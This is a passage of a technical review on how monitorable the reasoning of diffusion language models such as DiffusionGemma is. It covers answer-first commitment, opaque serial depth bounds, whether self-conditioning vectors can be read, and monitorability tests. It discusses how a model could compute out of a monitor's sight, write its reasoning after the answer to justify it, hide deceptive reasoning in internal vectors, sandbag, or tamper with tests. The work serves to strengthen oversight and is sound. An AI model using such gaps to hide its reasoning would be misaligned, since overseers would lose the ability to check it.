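LLaDA was robust to the displayed order in one study and lost accuracy to early commitment in the other. These results are compatible because the studies compare different things. Yu and colleagues changed the prompt but kept the same sampler, so a loss that occurs equally under both prompts cancels out. For example, suppose a model answers 75% of questions correctly whichever part the prompt asks for first, and a better sampler would raise both scores to 83%. Early commitment then lowers the model's accuracy by eight points, but the order gap is zero with either sampler.

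Yu and colleagues found that harder answers appear later, while Yeom and colleagues found that harder problems are more often answer-first, with the rate rising from 36% on the easiest MATH level to 92% on the hardest. Both findings can be true because answer-first status depends on the timing of the reasoning as well as the answer. On a hard problem, the answer may come somewhat later than usual while the reasoning is delayed much more. On GSM8K, the slight delay of harder answers disappeared once Yeom and colleagues accounted for the timing of the reasoning.

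### The squares example and lock-in

In DiffusionGemma, later reasoning can still correct an early answer, as it seems to have done when the model counted the squares between 400 and 800. Engels and colleagues had told it to state the answer before the reasoning. The full sequence also includes an earlier stage, before the model reached 9:

| Denoising step | Leading answer | State of the rest of the block |
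|---|---|---|
| 3 | one or two digits, about equally likely; 12 is the leading two-digit guess | two versions of the text, one position apart |
| 4 | 9, with moderate confidence | the one-digit version leads |
| 7 | 8, with high confidence | the reasoning contains the square roots of 400 and 800 |

At step 3, the model's predictions had not converged on the answer's length or its value. A two-digit answer takes up one more position, so every later word also had two possible positions. Once the predictions had converged on one digit, the model could change 9 to 8 without moving anything else.

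Engels and colleagues treat 9 as a mistake, but it is correct if "between" includes the endpoints, because 400 is 20 squared. If the endpoints are excluded, the answer is 8 (the squares of 21 through 28). The model may have corrected a counting error or changed its interpretation of the question. Either way, a monitor given only the finished text would miss the change.

The timing suggests that the reasoning led the model to replace 9 with 8. To confirm this, a researcher would have to keep the reasoning from forming and see whether the answer stayed at 9.

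Such corrections sometimes fail because the model locks in an early wrong answer, becoming certain of it and the words around it before finishing the reasoning. A difference in length between the wrong and correct answers often makes correction harder. If the answer to the squares question had been two digits long, for example, it might have been much harder to reach after step 4. Lock-in also occurred when the lengths matched. Engels and colleagues suggest that a correction may require the model to stay uncertain about the answer until the reasoning has settled. They leave open how often DiffusionGemma writes reasoning to justify an answer it has already reached.

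### Replacing the reasoning with random tokens

An informal experiment on DiffusionGemma comes closest to a truncation test for text inside a block. The experimenters replaced part of the model's reasoning with random tokens and held those tokens fixed at every denoising step so the model couldn't repair them. They measured the answer's dependence on the reasoning as the fraction of runs in which the answer differed from the one the model gave with its original reasoning held fixed. A change in six runs out of ten would give a dependence of 0.6.

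The problems were trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, counting tasks, hard arithmetic and multi-step chains. Three language models rated each problem's difficulty. The experimenters also recorded the step after which the answer stopped changing, taking the median of five runs. On harder problems, dependence tended to be greater and the answer tended to settle later. The answer settled after the reasoning when dependence was high, and generally before it when dependence was low.

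This fits the finding by Boppana and colleagues that autoregressive models also settled on their answers early when questions were easy. It's encouraging for monitoring, because the reasoning seems to matter most on the problems where people would most want to read it. But the set of problems was small, and the comparison of settling times used only one run per problem. The correlation may also come from combining four kinds of problem that differ from one another.

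The measure of dependence has two weaknesses. First, a model is usually less sure of its answer to a hard problem, so any disturbance might change the answer, even one that removed nothing the model had used. Corrupting an equal amount of irrelevant text would help to show whether the answer depended on the reasoning or was just easily changed. Second, an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was unnecessary, because DiffusionGemma may work out the missing steps internally even when it can't write them.

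### What commit order can prove

In a masked model that never re-masks, words committed after the answer cannot change it. If backfill is 77%, then 77% of the reasoning was committed after the answer and so, as written text, had no effect on it.

The positions of those words may still have affected the answer before the words appeared. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that a model makes predictions for many blanks it isn't yet filling, and that the answer position can use the internal representations at those blanks. The model may therefore do a calculation at blank positions, fill in the answer, and write the calculation down afterwards. That text would count as backfill but could still accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Yeom and colleagues likewise warn against treating an early answer as a guess, since the model may have made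 several full passes through the network before producing it.

Reasoning that is committed before the answer could have influenced it but didn't necessarily do so, just as in an autoregressive model. In DiffusionGemma, the order in which the reasoning and answer settle doesn't even show which could have influenced the other. An answer that stays the same from step 4 could still have changed until the block ended, and the later reasoning may have kept it in place. Ties like those in the measurements by Asaria and colleagues can also make it impossible to tell whether the answer or the reasoning came first.

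The sampler can also impose an order unrelated to how the model reasons. With the gate, none of LLaDA-8B's MATH responses were answer-first, but only because the model couldn't reach the answer position earlier. *Schedule-Calibrated Commitment Order in Blockwise Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that filling blocks in sequence can produce a strong left-to-right correlation even if the order inside each block is random or reversed. *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs* (2026) reports that in LaViDa, a diffusion model that also handles images, switching to a schedule with short blocks reduced the share of the explanation still unwritten when the answer settled from 89.4% to 1.7%. The short blocks made the answer position unavailable until the earlier text was complete.

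Researchers therefore have to delay the answer, corrupt the reasoning or force a different conclusion to learn whether the reasoning affected the answer. *The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) poses the related question of whether a decision still responds to evidence that arrives after the model has committed to an answer or a rationale. Such tests need extra runs, so an operator could use commit order to choose which answers to test.

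## How much can the model compute between readable states?

When DiffusionGemma works out an answer before it writes the reasoning, a monitor can follow the calculation only by reading what the model passes from one step to the next. The model passes on a draft made of ordinary tokens and a set of vectors, which are long lists of numbers that people can't read without some form of translation. If nobody can translate the vectors, the model can do far more hidden computation than an autoregressive model of similar size.

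### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computation that a model can perform without passing through a state that people can read. "Serial" means that each operation needs the result of the one before it, so a million multiplications count as one step if none depends on another.

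Brown-Cohen and colleagues use circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory. A circuit breaks a computation into small operations, called gates, with wires that carry each result to the gates that use it. A gate may combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to a single number. The depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is roughly the time the computation would take on a machine with unlimited processors. Counting a network's layers would be simpler, but researchers would have to agree on what a layer is, and an attention layer does more successive work than a plain linear one.

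Because a gate accepts at most two numbers, a long sum takes several steps. To add four numbers, the circuit adds two pairs at the same time and then adds the two results, which gives a depth of 2. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

The example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero.

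| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer (one input) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

If people can read only the input and the output, the opaque serial depth is 9. If they could also read the four numbers that leave the first hidden layer, the longest unreadable stretch would run from there to the output, and the depth would fall to 7. If they could read the results of both hidden layers, it would fall to 4.

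Many circuits can compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest. Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so published figures are upper bounds, each taken from one circuit known to compute the function. The definition also excludes enormous circuits, because otherwise a table listing the output for every possible input would make almost any computation look shallow.

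Brown-Cohen and colleagues released software that calculates such a bound from a model's code in a few seconds. It misses some shortcuts that a person would notice. For the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, it gives a bound of 14,856, compared with 11,662 when calculated by hand.

### Why a shallow model has to reason in words

In an autoregressive model, every token it writes is a readable state. The longest opaque path is therefore a single pass through the network, however long the output. For Gemma 3 1B, a small autoregressive model, the bound calculated by hand is

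4,370 + 8 · log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the context. At the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens this comes to 4,490, and halving the context would remove only 8 steps.

A chain of thought of 1,000 tokens lets the model perform up to 1,000 passes in sequence, with a readable token between each pass and the next. If a task needs more successive steps than one pass contains, some of the work has to go through those tokens. Complexity theorists believe that such tasks exist. Under widely accepted conjectures, some problems that a computer can solve in reasonable time, including certain planning problems, have no shallow circuit of reasonable size, so adding more parallel computation wouldn't help with them.

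The argument no longer holds if the model can reason without producing words. COCONUT, an experimental method from Meta, feeds the network's last internal vector back into its first layer instead of choosing a token. If people can't read these vectors, 1,000 such steps let the model compute, between readable states, to 1,000 times the depth of one pass.

Depth limits what a model could compute between readable states, but it doesn't show what the model has learned to compute there. A deep model may use its extra steps only to correct grammar. A harmful decision that takes only a few steps can fit inside one pass of even a shallow model and never appear in its text.

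### What DiffusionGemma carries between steps

After each of DiffusionGemma's denoising steps, the software computes a self-conditioning vector for every position in the block:

s = softmax(ℓ / τ) · W

Here ℓ is the model's raw scores for the tokens in its vocabulary at that position, and τ is the sampler's temperature. Softmax converts the scaled scores into probabilities. W is the embedding matrix, which holds the vector, or embedding, that the network uses to represent each token in its input. So s is an average of the token embeddings, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

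Real embeddings contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an invented example. Suppose the embeddings of "Always", "Never" and "Rarely" are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and the model gives these words probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. The vector is

0.5 · (2, 0) + 0.4 · (0, 2) + 0.1 · (1, 1) = (1.1, 0.9)

In the next pass, the model sends this vector through a small network and adds the output to the embedding of the draft's token at that position. All the vectors are zero in the first pass, since there are no earlier predictions.

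The vectors preserve information that the draft loses. In the bleach example, the draft showed only "harbour" at the first position. A model that received only the draft would have to recompute its candidates for that word, but DiffusionGemma also receives a blend of "Always" and "Never" there.

Different probabilities can produce the same blend. Probabilities of 55% for "Always" and 45% for "Never" would also give (1.1, 0.9), with no contribution from "Rarely". The same can happen in real models because they have many more tokens in their vocabularies than numbers in each vector. Gemma 3 1B, for example, has 262,144 tokens and vectors of 1,152 numbers. A monitor can avoid this ambiguity by recording the probabilities, which the sampler has to compute anyway.

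### Two bounds that differ by a factor of 26

Engels and colleagues ran the depth calculator on DiffusionGemma and on Gemma 4 26B A4B, the autoregressive model it was built from. They treated the prompt and the finished text as readable in every case. They calculated two bounds for DiffusionGemma, one assuming that people can read the states between denoising steps and one assuming that they can't.

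| Model | States between steps | Upper bound on depth | Relative to Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | – | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma | unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |
| DiffusionGemma | readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |

All three figures assume a context of 256,000 tokens. The figure of 608,016 also assumes that the model uses all 48 denoising steps. If people can read the states between steps, the longest opaque path covers only one step, so its length doesn't depend on the number of steps.

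Adaptive stopping usually ends a block after 12 to 16 steps, and Engels and colleagues estimate that the usual depth is about a third of the maximum. The two bounds for DiffusionGemma allow a closer estimate, because they differ by 584,445, or exactly 12,435 for each of the 47 additional steps. At that rate, the bound is 160,356 for a block with 12 steps and 210,096 for one with 16, about 8 to 10 times Gemma 4's bound. Further blocks don't raise the bound, because each block becomes finished text before the next one begins.

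The ratio of 28.6 is inexact because the calculator counts sorting as depth, although the sorting is done only for efficiency and adds nothing to the reasoning. The 26B model sends each token to a few of its many specialised sub-networks, called experts, and its code sorts the tokens by expert and later restores their order. Its bound is 21,235, well above the 13,750 of the larger Gemma 4 31B. Since Gemma 4's bound covers sorting over the whole context, while a denoising step sorts only 256 tokens, the ratio would probably be higher without the sorting. The formula that Engels and colleagues derive by hand leaves it out and gives a ratio close to 48, the number of steps.

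### Limiting the vectors to a few tokens

Whether people can read the self-conditioning vectors determines which of DiffusionGemma's bounds applies. As a general test of readability, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing a state with a version that keeps only the meaning a person would find in it, and seeing whether the model still performs as well. If performance drops, the model may have been using information in the state that a person would not find.

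Engels and colleagues ran a test of this kind by removing most of the candidates from the vector at every position after every denoising step. In one version they kept the eight most probable tokens, and in the other they kept every token with a probability above 3%.

Suppose the model gives "Always" 50%, "Never" 40% and "Rarely" 4%, and scatters the remaining 6% over thousands of other tokens. The three words are above the 3% limit, so they keep their probabilities, and the software spreads the 6% evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. If the model had stored a partial result in the pattern of tiny probabilities, evening them out would erase it.

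Neither limit lowered performance on the benchmarks, which covered programming, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. On every benchmark, the model reasoned in writing before it answered. On tasks like these, DiffusionGemma evidently doesn't depend on information hidden among its improbable candidate tokens. If the remaining tokens are readable, the lower depth bound of 23,571 applies.

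Even then, a monitor would have to read up to 24,576 candidates for a block that takes 12 steps, with eight candidates at each of 256 positions per step, compared with 256 tokens in the finished text. The 3% limit lowers this number wherever the model is fairly sure, since a position with one token at 98% can't have a second above 3%. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring these states would require much longer and more expensive prompts. The surviving tokens also keep their exact probabilities, so the state still contains numbers as well as words.

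The limits could do harm on rare problems without noticeably changing benchmark averages. Engels and colleagues list finding such problems as an open question.

### What the remaining tokens are

A list of tokens is readable only if the tokens make sense where they appear. A model could in principle use "lamp" and "kettle" as a private code for two stages of a calculation. Engels and colleagues tested whether the surviving tokens looked like ordinary drafting by having DiffusionGemma answer 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each answer could be up to four blocks long. They switched off early stopping, so every block went through all 48 steps.

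They then compared each candidate with the finished text and assigned it to the first category that fitted:

1. the final token at the same position
2. a final token up to ten positions away
3. a token similar in meaning to the final one at that position
4. a token similar in meaning to a nearby final token
5. none of these, which they counted as uninterpretable

A token counted as similar if it was among the 50 nearest neighbours of the final token in the embeddings of Gemma 4 31B. The comparison excluded the padding at the end of the answers.

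With the 3% limit, more than 85% of the candidates fell into one of the first four categories even in the earliest steps. Most were guesses at the token that eventually appeared there or nearby. The rest aren't necessarily a code. *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, a summary of the same work by Engels, McDougall and colleagues, suggests that some may belong to alternative versions of the sentence or be readable intermediate results.

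With the eight-token limit, many more candidates remained unexplained, especially in late steps. By then the model often gives one token nearly all the probability, but the limit still keeps seven others, whose order is weak evidence of what the model is doing. The full 48 steps probably contained more of these low-probability candidates than ordinary use would, since normal runs stop after 12 to 16 steps. The 3% limit removes most of them without lowering benchmark scores. This is better evidence that the model doesn't need them than the benchmark results with the eight-token limit, which left them in place.

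The categories are also broad. A candidate can match any of 21 final tokens or their neighbours, which allows up to 1,071 matches. Common words such as "the" will often match by chance, and a comparison with the finished text of an unrelated answer would show how often. The similarity measure can also match words with opposite meanings, which often have similar embeddings because they appear in similar sentences. "Always" might therefore count as an explained guess at "Never", even though a monitor should catch that change.

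### Is one token enough?

In an informal follow-up, other researchers reduced each vector to its single most probable token. With DiffusionGemma's default sampler, the model often got stuck repeating one token and never reached an answer. They then made the sampler more cautious.

| Setting | Default | Gentler sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum denoising steps | 48 | 96 |
| Temperature, first to last step | 0.8 to 0.4 | 1.0 to 0.5 |
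| Entropy limit | 0.1 | 0.02 |

These changes prevented most of the loops, and accuracy stayed close to that of the unrestricted model. The earlier losses therefore seem to come mainly from giving the model inputs unlike those it was trained on, combined with a sampler that accepts tokens quickly. Engels and colleagues had similarly warned that spreading the leftover probability evenly over the vocabulary produces unusual vectors, which could make the damage look worse than it is.

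Engels and colleagues report that keeping eight tokens or applying a 3% cut-off were the strictest limits that did not reduce performance, so the losses in their chart come from tighter limits. The follow-up's statement that performance dropped significantly when the original study kept only the top candidates is therefore too broad. Both studies find that eight tokens are enough with the default sampler, and the follow-up adds that one token is usually enough with a gentler sampler.

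The sampler that accepts fewer tokens per pass would make the state between steps much easier for an operator to read, with one candidate per position instead of eight. Generation would be slower, because the model may need up to twice as many passes.

### When less probable candidates change the result

The same follow-up looked for tasks in which the model uses more than its leading candidate. One prompt asked DiffusionGemma to pick a letter from A to W and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. Without intervention, the model usually answered "G, J". The experimenters paused it partway through and raised the probability of H at the first position, while keeping G the most likely letter there. One step later, the model's leading candidate for the second letter changed from J to K, which is three places after H.

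A monitor that read only the most probable token at the first position would have recorded G throughout, and that record would not have explained why the second letter changed.

The experimenters also raised several letters at once, and the probabilities of all the corresponding answers rose together more often than chance would predict. The model can apparently carry out the same shift on several letters in parallel, which is one of the theoretical advantages of reasoning in vectors. A simple way for a network to do this would be to arrange the letters in a circle. Moving three places is then a rotation, and rotating a blend of letters gives the same blend of the rotated letters. The experimenters found no significant effect when the prompt asked for a harder operation, either multiplying the letter's position by three or taking an absolute value.

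In the letter task, the experimenters had put the extra probability there themselves. They found a case without such interference when they asked for a word-level palindrome, a sentence whose words read the same in either direction. For the first few steps, the leading draft was "All leaves fall when leaves fall all." Meanwhile, "All for one and one for all" rose from almost no probability, overtook the first sentence and became the answer. When the experimenters kept removing the second sentence's probability from the vectors, the switch never happened.

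The switch also improved the answer. The second sentence is a palindrome, but the first isn't, since its second word is "leaves" and its second-to-last is "fall". Keeping only the leading token would therefore have removed a candidate the model needed to get this task right.

In both tasks, the less probable candidates were ordinary letters and words with their usual meanings, so a monitor that recorded the top few candidates could have followed what happened. The experimenters found no case where the vectors carried a complex calculation that people couldn't read. They had to search for tasks where the less probable candidates mattered, which suggests that such tasks are uncommon, but the search was too small to show how common they are.

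### Readable states and unexplained changes

Reading the state after every step doesn't reveal how the model got from one state to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a draft that reads "The answer is 8" followed by one that reads "The answer is 7". A reader can see that the model changed its best guess but not why, because the reason is in the computation during the pass between the two drafts.

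Engels and McDougall's team distinguishes variable transparency, the ability to understand individual states, from algorithmic transparency, the ability to reconstruct the process from those states. An autoregressive chain of thought often provides both, because models imitate the way people set out their reasoning step by step. In a diffusion block, all 256 tokens can change in the same pass, and each can depend on any other. The team found DiffusionGemma's states largely readable but considers the model less algorithmically transparent than Gemma 4.

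Opaque serial depth doesn't measure how well readable text explains a model's answer, so a diffusion model with readable drafts can have nearly the same depth as an autoregressive model even if the drafts explain much less. The truncation results also don't show whether DiffusionGemma uses its additional steps to solve harder problems without written reasoning. Engels and colleagues propose testing this with questions that require several steps of arithmetic or several linked facts, answered without a chain of thought. If DiffusionGemma did much better than Gemma 4, that would be direct evidence of extra computation inside the block.

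### Redwood Research's stricter standard

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have proposed a version of the measure that treats DiffusionGemma differently. An earlier version of their work appeared on the organisation's blog in September 2026. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, wanted a figure that a company could calculate before training a model, from its design, training plan and intended use. They therefore can't rely on tests of whether people understand the finished model's internal states. Instead, a state counts as a readable bottleneck if it meets these conditions:

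- **Origin in human material.** The model first learned to produce text, code, images or similar material at that point by imitating examples that people can understand.
- **No new symbols.** The state contains only tokens whose meanings come from that training, apart from a few special markers such as the end-of-sequence token.
- **No change of use.** Developers haven't altered the model so that it treats those tokens as another type of data, such as a text encoding of its own activations.

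They add that training must not pass gradients, the signals used to adjust a network's parameters, backwards through the state. Doing so would tune the state to help the next stage of computation, whether or not people could still understand it.

The resulting measure is called NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. For a standard transformer it is approximately

L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

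where L is the number of layers, d the length of the internal vectors, S the number of tokens in the context, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With the dimensions of Gemma 3 1B (26 layers, vectors of 1,152 numbers and 32,768 tokens), the formula gives 26 · (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated 4,490 by hand for the same model. Part of the difference comes from the gates, which in the Redwood version can perform any operation on two 32-bit numbers. Absolute depths from the two papers therefore aren't comparable, and Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret designs report theirs as a multiple of a publicly known model's.

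The two approaches agree on most designs but part ways over blends of tokens:

| Design | What passes between steps | Google DeepMind papers | NLS depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive chain of thought | one token | readable | readable |
| LLaDA and Dream | a draft of tokens and blanks | readable | readable |
| Autoregressive reasoning with blended tokens | an average of token embeddings | readable | opaque |
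| DiffusionGemma | a draft, plus a blend for each position | largely readable | opaque |
| COCONUT | an internal vector | uncertain, depends on training | opaque |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept blended tokens because the blends still consist of tokens and the methods they discuss leave the model's training unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues reject them because an average of embeddings never occurs as an input in ordinary text. Neither argument fits DiffusionGemma neatly. Its vectors are blends of tokens, but its developers trained it to receive them, so the second reason for accepting them doesn't apply. The truncation experiments partly fill that gap with direct evidence.

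Sheffield and colleagues consider that evidence worthwhile but doubt that interpreting internal states can fully replace a readable chain of thought. They also expect such methods to work less well on larger models, but neither group has tested this on a larger diffusion model.

NLS depth depends partly on how an operator runs a model, so DiffusionGemma's classification might change. If the operator passed on only the top token at each position and used the gentler sampler, the model's state would resemble LLaDA's. Reclassifying it would still require deciding whether its earlier training with blended vectors disqualifies it.

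LLaDA and Dream count as shallow even though Sheffield and colleagues suspect that text diffusion produces less legible reasoning than writing from left to right. They discuss a stricter rule that would also limit how much text a model may produce in one pass. The rule would allow one sentence per pass but not 10,000 tokens, and DiffusionGemma's 256-token block falls between the two. They left it out of their main definition because they don't expect it to matter in practice at present. One argument against the rule is that limiting a model to a few tokens per pass increases the pressure to hide information in them.

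Such differences would be large compared with those between current autoregressive models. According to Sheffield and colleagues, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said GPT-6 Astra is less than twice as deep as GPT-4. They think Astra may still be two to three times deeper than OpenAI's previous models. Its chain of thought is also substantially harder to monitor than theirs, although the cause is unclear. If DiffusionGemma's vectors were unreadable, its usual increase over Gemma 4 would be 8 to 10 times, which is several times larger than Astra's possible increase.

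### Other designs and heavier reinforcement learning

Engels and colleagues warn against applying their results to other diffusion models. DiffusionGemma converts its predictions into probabilities and multiplies them by the embedding matrix before passing them on, which pulls the vectors towards the meanings of actual tokens. If a model passed on its raw internal activations instead, they would not be pulled towards those meanings, and a short list of tokens might capture little of what the activations contain. Larger blocks would also let a model do more of its reasoning before any text became final.

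Training could have the same effect without any change in design. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the drafts of diffusion models to be readable because developers usually train them one denoising step at a time and compare each result directly with human text. If training ran several steps and scored only the final result, it would also reward drafts and vectors for being useful to the next step, whether or not they resembled language. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers creates this pressure. DiffusionGemma went through some reinforcement learning and still performed well with truncated vectors, but Engels and colleagues think a large amount of it could make a model's internal states significantly more opaque.

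They also concede that their case for readability isn't conclusive. Even an ordinary chain of thought can mislead, and researchers who label a vector "interpretable" because it translates into plausible words may then overlook deceptive reasoning inside it.

They want developers to repeat these tests on every new model. A developer could run the truncation test after each stage of training and check whether scores have begun to fall at a limit that didn't lower them before. Given the loops in the follow-up, a developer who sees such a drop has reason to rerun the test with a gentler sampler before concluding that the model has started to reason in a form people can't read.

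## Is the finished text enough, or does a monitor need the drafts?

People can apparently read most of what DiffusionGemma passes between denoising steps, but doing so takes extra work, and most monitors see only the finished text. Operators can ignore the drafts if the finished text already contains what a monitor needs. Engels and colleagues checked this by running DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 through monitoring tests that OpenAI had built for autoregressive models, and the two models scored about the same. The researchers also found cases in which a draft contained a reasoning step that was missing from the finished text.

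### Three kinds of monitoring test

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. That ability depends on how much the model reveals and how well the monitor reads it. OpenAI's suite has 13 evaluations across 24 environments, and the evaluations fall into three groups.

In an intervention test, researchers change the prompt and check whether a monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed. For example, they might hint in a multiple-choice question that the answer is B. If the model then picks B far more often, a monitor reading its reasoning should find evidence that the hint influenced its answers.

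Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions. Human experts list the possible routes, such as the theorems any correct proof needs, and the monitor has to find one of these routes in the model's reasoning.

Outcome-property tests require a property that researchers can verify from the output. For example, if a coding task is impossible but the model's program passes all the checks, the model must have tampered with them. The monitor should find signs of tampering in the reasoning or the actions.

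None of these tests requires the chain of thought to record the whole computation. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication. A monitor that knows this fact can still follow the calculation. By the same standard, a diffusion model could write its reasoning after its answer and still score well, as long as the monitor draws the right conclusion from that reasoning.

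### How the score works

The tests use a score called G-mean squared. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives it as a simple product:

G-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of clean cases that it clears. Suppose a model cheats in 40 of 100 runs. The monitor flags 30 of these and clears 54 of the 60 honest runs. Its sensitivity is 30/40 = 0.75, its specificity is 54/60 = 0.90, and its score is the product of the two, 0.675.

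A monitor that flagged every run would catch all the cheating but clear no honest runs, so it would score zero. A monitor that flagged runs at random with probability q would score q(1 − q), which is at most 0.25. A score of 0.5 is therefore well above chance, unlike on scales where guessing scores 0.5.

Intervention tests need a correction, because nobody can tell in which individual runs the hint made the difference. Suppose the model picks B in 20% of runs without the hint and in 80% of runs with it. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 80 percentage points, or 75% of the B answers. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies another design with extra hidden computation, writes the corrected sensitivity as

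min(share of these answers flagged / R, 1), where R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₀ and p₁ are the rates without and with the hint. If the monitor flags 60% of the B answers given after a hint, its sensitivity is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) computes specificity as the geometric mean of two rates. If these are 100% and 81%, the mean is √(1 × 0.81) = 0.90, and the final score is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72.

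This correction overstates a monitor's sensitivity when the hint has little effect. If the hint raised the rate from 30% to 33%, R would be 1/11, and a monitor that flagged one B answer in eleven would receive the maximum sensitivity score. About half of all useless hints will also seem to have a small positive effect by chance.

Guan and colleagues now run each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it. They use 60% of the runs to decide whether the intervention had an effect and the rest to calculate the score, so the same chance result can't affect both. A question qualifies if the measured effect is more than 1.96 times its standard error. With 18 runs in each condition, a rise from 30% to 60% would just miss this threshold. They report no score for a test when fewer than 10% of its questions qualify.

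Scores on a test for sandbagging, which means deliberately giving wrong answers, had earlier seemed to fall during a large training run. The stricter filter left too few questions with a measurable effect to support any score. On many of the remaining questions, the model was making unintentional mistakes, so the monitor had no sandbagging to detect.

Process tests measure only sensitivity, which is half of what the full score measures. A model that solved the problem must have used one of the listed routes, so there are no negative cases on which to measure the monitor's false positives. A monitor that claimed to find a theorem in every solution would score very well. For this reason, *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which uses several of the same tests, reports only sensitivity for them.

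### DiffusionGemma compared with Gemma 4

Engels and colleagues ran both models on the twelve tests in this table. Six allowed a comparison.

| Test | What the monitor looks for | Compared? |
|---|---|---|
| DAFT | a hint's influence on science and mathematics answers | yes |
| GPQA | a hint's influence on graduate-level science answers | yes |
| GPQA Encoded | the influence of a hint written in cipher | yes |
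| Scruples, "wrong" | agreement with a user who thinks someone acted wrongly | yes |
| Process AIME | theorems needed for competition mathematics | yes |
| Process GPQA | theorems needed for physics problems | yes |
| AIME | a hint's influence on competition mathematics | no, too little effect |
| Memory Advice | bias from demographic details in stored user memories | no, too little effect |
| Scruples, first person | siding with a user who tells the story as their own | no, too little effect |
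| Scruples, "right" | agreement with a user who thinks someone did nothing wrong | no, too little effect |
| WMDP Sandbagging | wrong answers given to avoid a threatened deletion | no, too little effect |
| Flaky Tools | lying about having read a chart that was missing | no, DiffusionGemma never lied |

"Too little effect" means that at least one of the two models didn't respond enough to the changed prompt. The monitor read the whole finished response, including the chain of thought. Engels and colleagues present the scores in a chart with 95% confidence intervals and conclude that the two models are similarly monitorable.

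Two similar scores can both be low. OpenAI, for example, found its own models very hard to monitor on Scruples. The comparison also doesn't show how much the chain of thought contributed to the score, because the monitor saw the answer too. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that read only actions and answers.

The six remaining tests cover hints, one form of flattery and the use of theorems. The discarded tests include those for demographic bias, sandbagging and lying, which are closer to what operators want to catch. DiffusionGemma never lied about the missing chart, so that test couldn't show whether a monitor would catch lies. The comparison is therefore evidence of how well both models reveal ordinary influences on their answers. It contains no usable outcome-property test, so it provides little evidence about detecting misconduct.

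In an informal check of the hint tests, other researchers ran three autoregressive models on sets of mathematics and science questions, and on average only 3% to 24% of the questions passed the filter. Which questions pass also depends on the model, since a hint may sway one model but not another. Two models can therefore get similar scores on largely different questions.

DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought than Gemma 4 on every monitorability test. OpenAI found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so Engels and colleagues expect that the shorter chains lowered DiffusionGemma's scores. If so, DiffusionGemma might do better than Gemma 4 at equal length. They couldn't check this because developers can't set the amount of reasoning in either model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the same tests to a different model and avoids part of this problem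 by comparing it with a model that has several reasoning-effort settings.

### Most of the tested reasoning crossed from block to block

The largest gap in the comparison concerns answer length. DiffusionGemma's responses to these tests spanned many blocks, and the model is autoregressive between blocks. Any intermediate result it uses in a later block must therefore pass through the finished text, where a monitor can read it.

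That restriction doesn't apply inside a block. DiffusionGemma could score as well as Gemma 4 on an answer that spans sixteen blocks and much worse on one that fits into a single block. Engels and colleagues didn't measure monitorability within a single block, which they list as both a limitation and an open problem. It would matter more for future models with larger blocks.

A test would need problems that the model can solve in fewer than 256 tokens, including both reasoning and answer. It would also need a fair comparison, because short reasoning is harder to monitor in any model. One option is to run DiffusionGemma from left to right with the same parameters and length limit. If it scored lower with diffusion, the generation method would probably be the cause.

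### A digit that turns into "Gold"

Engels and colleagues found the clearest example of missing reasoning in a number puzzle. They asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence similar to the Fibonacci numbers, where each term depends on earlier ones, and to replace any 3 in the units place with "Gold".

The following run is invented to show the difficulty. Each term is the sum of the two before it.

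| Stage | Leading draft |
|---|---|
| Early | 1, 2, 3, 5, then mostly undecided |
| Middle | 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34 |
| Finished | 1, 2, Gold, 5, 8, 1Gold, 21, 34 |

The model needs the 3 to calculate 2 + 3 = 5 and 3 + 5 = 8, but it must not leave the 3 in the answer. (The 3 in 34 stays because it is in the tens position.) An autoregressive model that answers directly has to write "Gold" and then treat it as a 3 in later sums. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's autoregressive models, can't do the task without a chain of thought.

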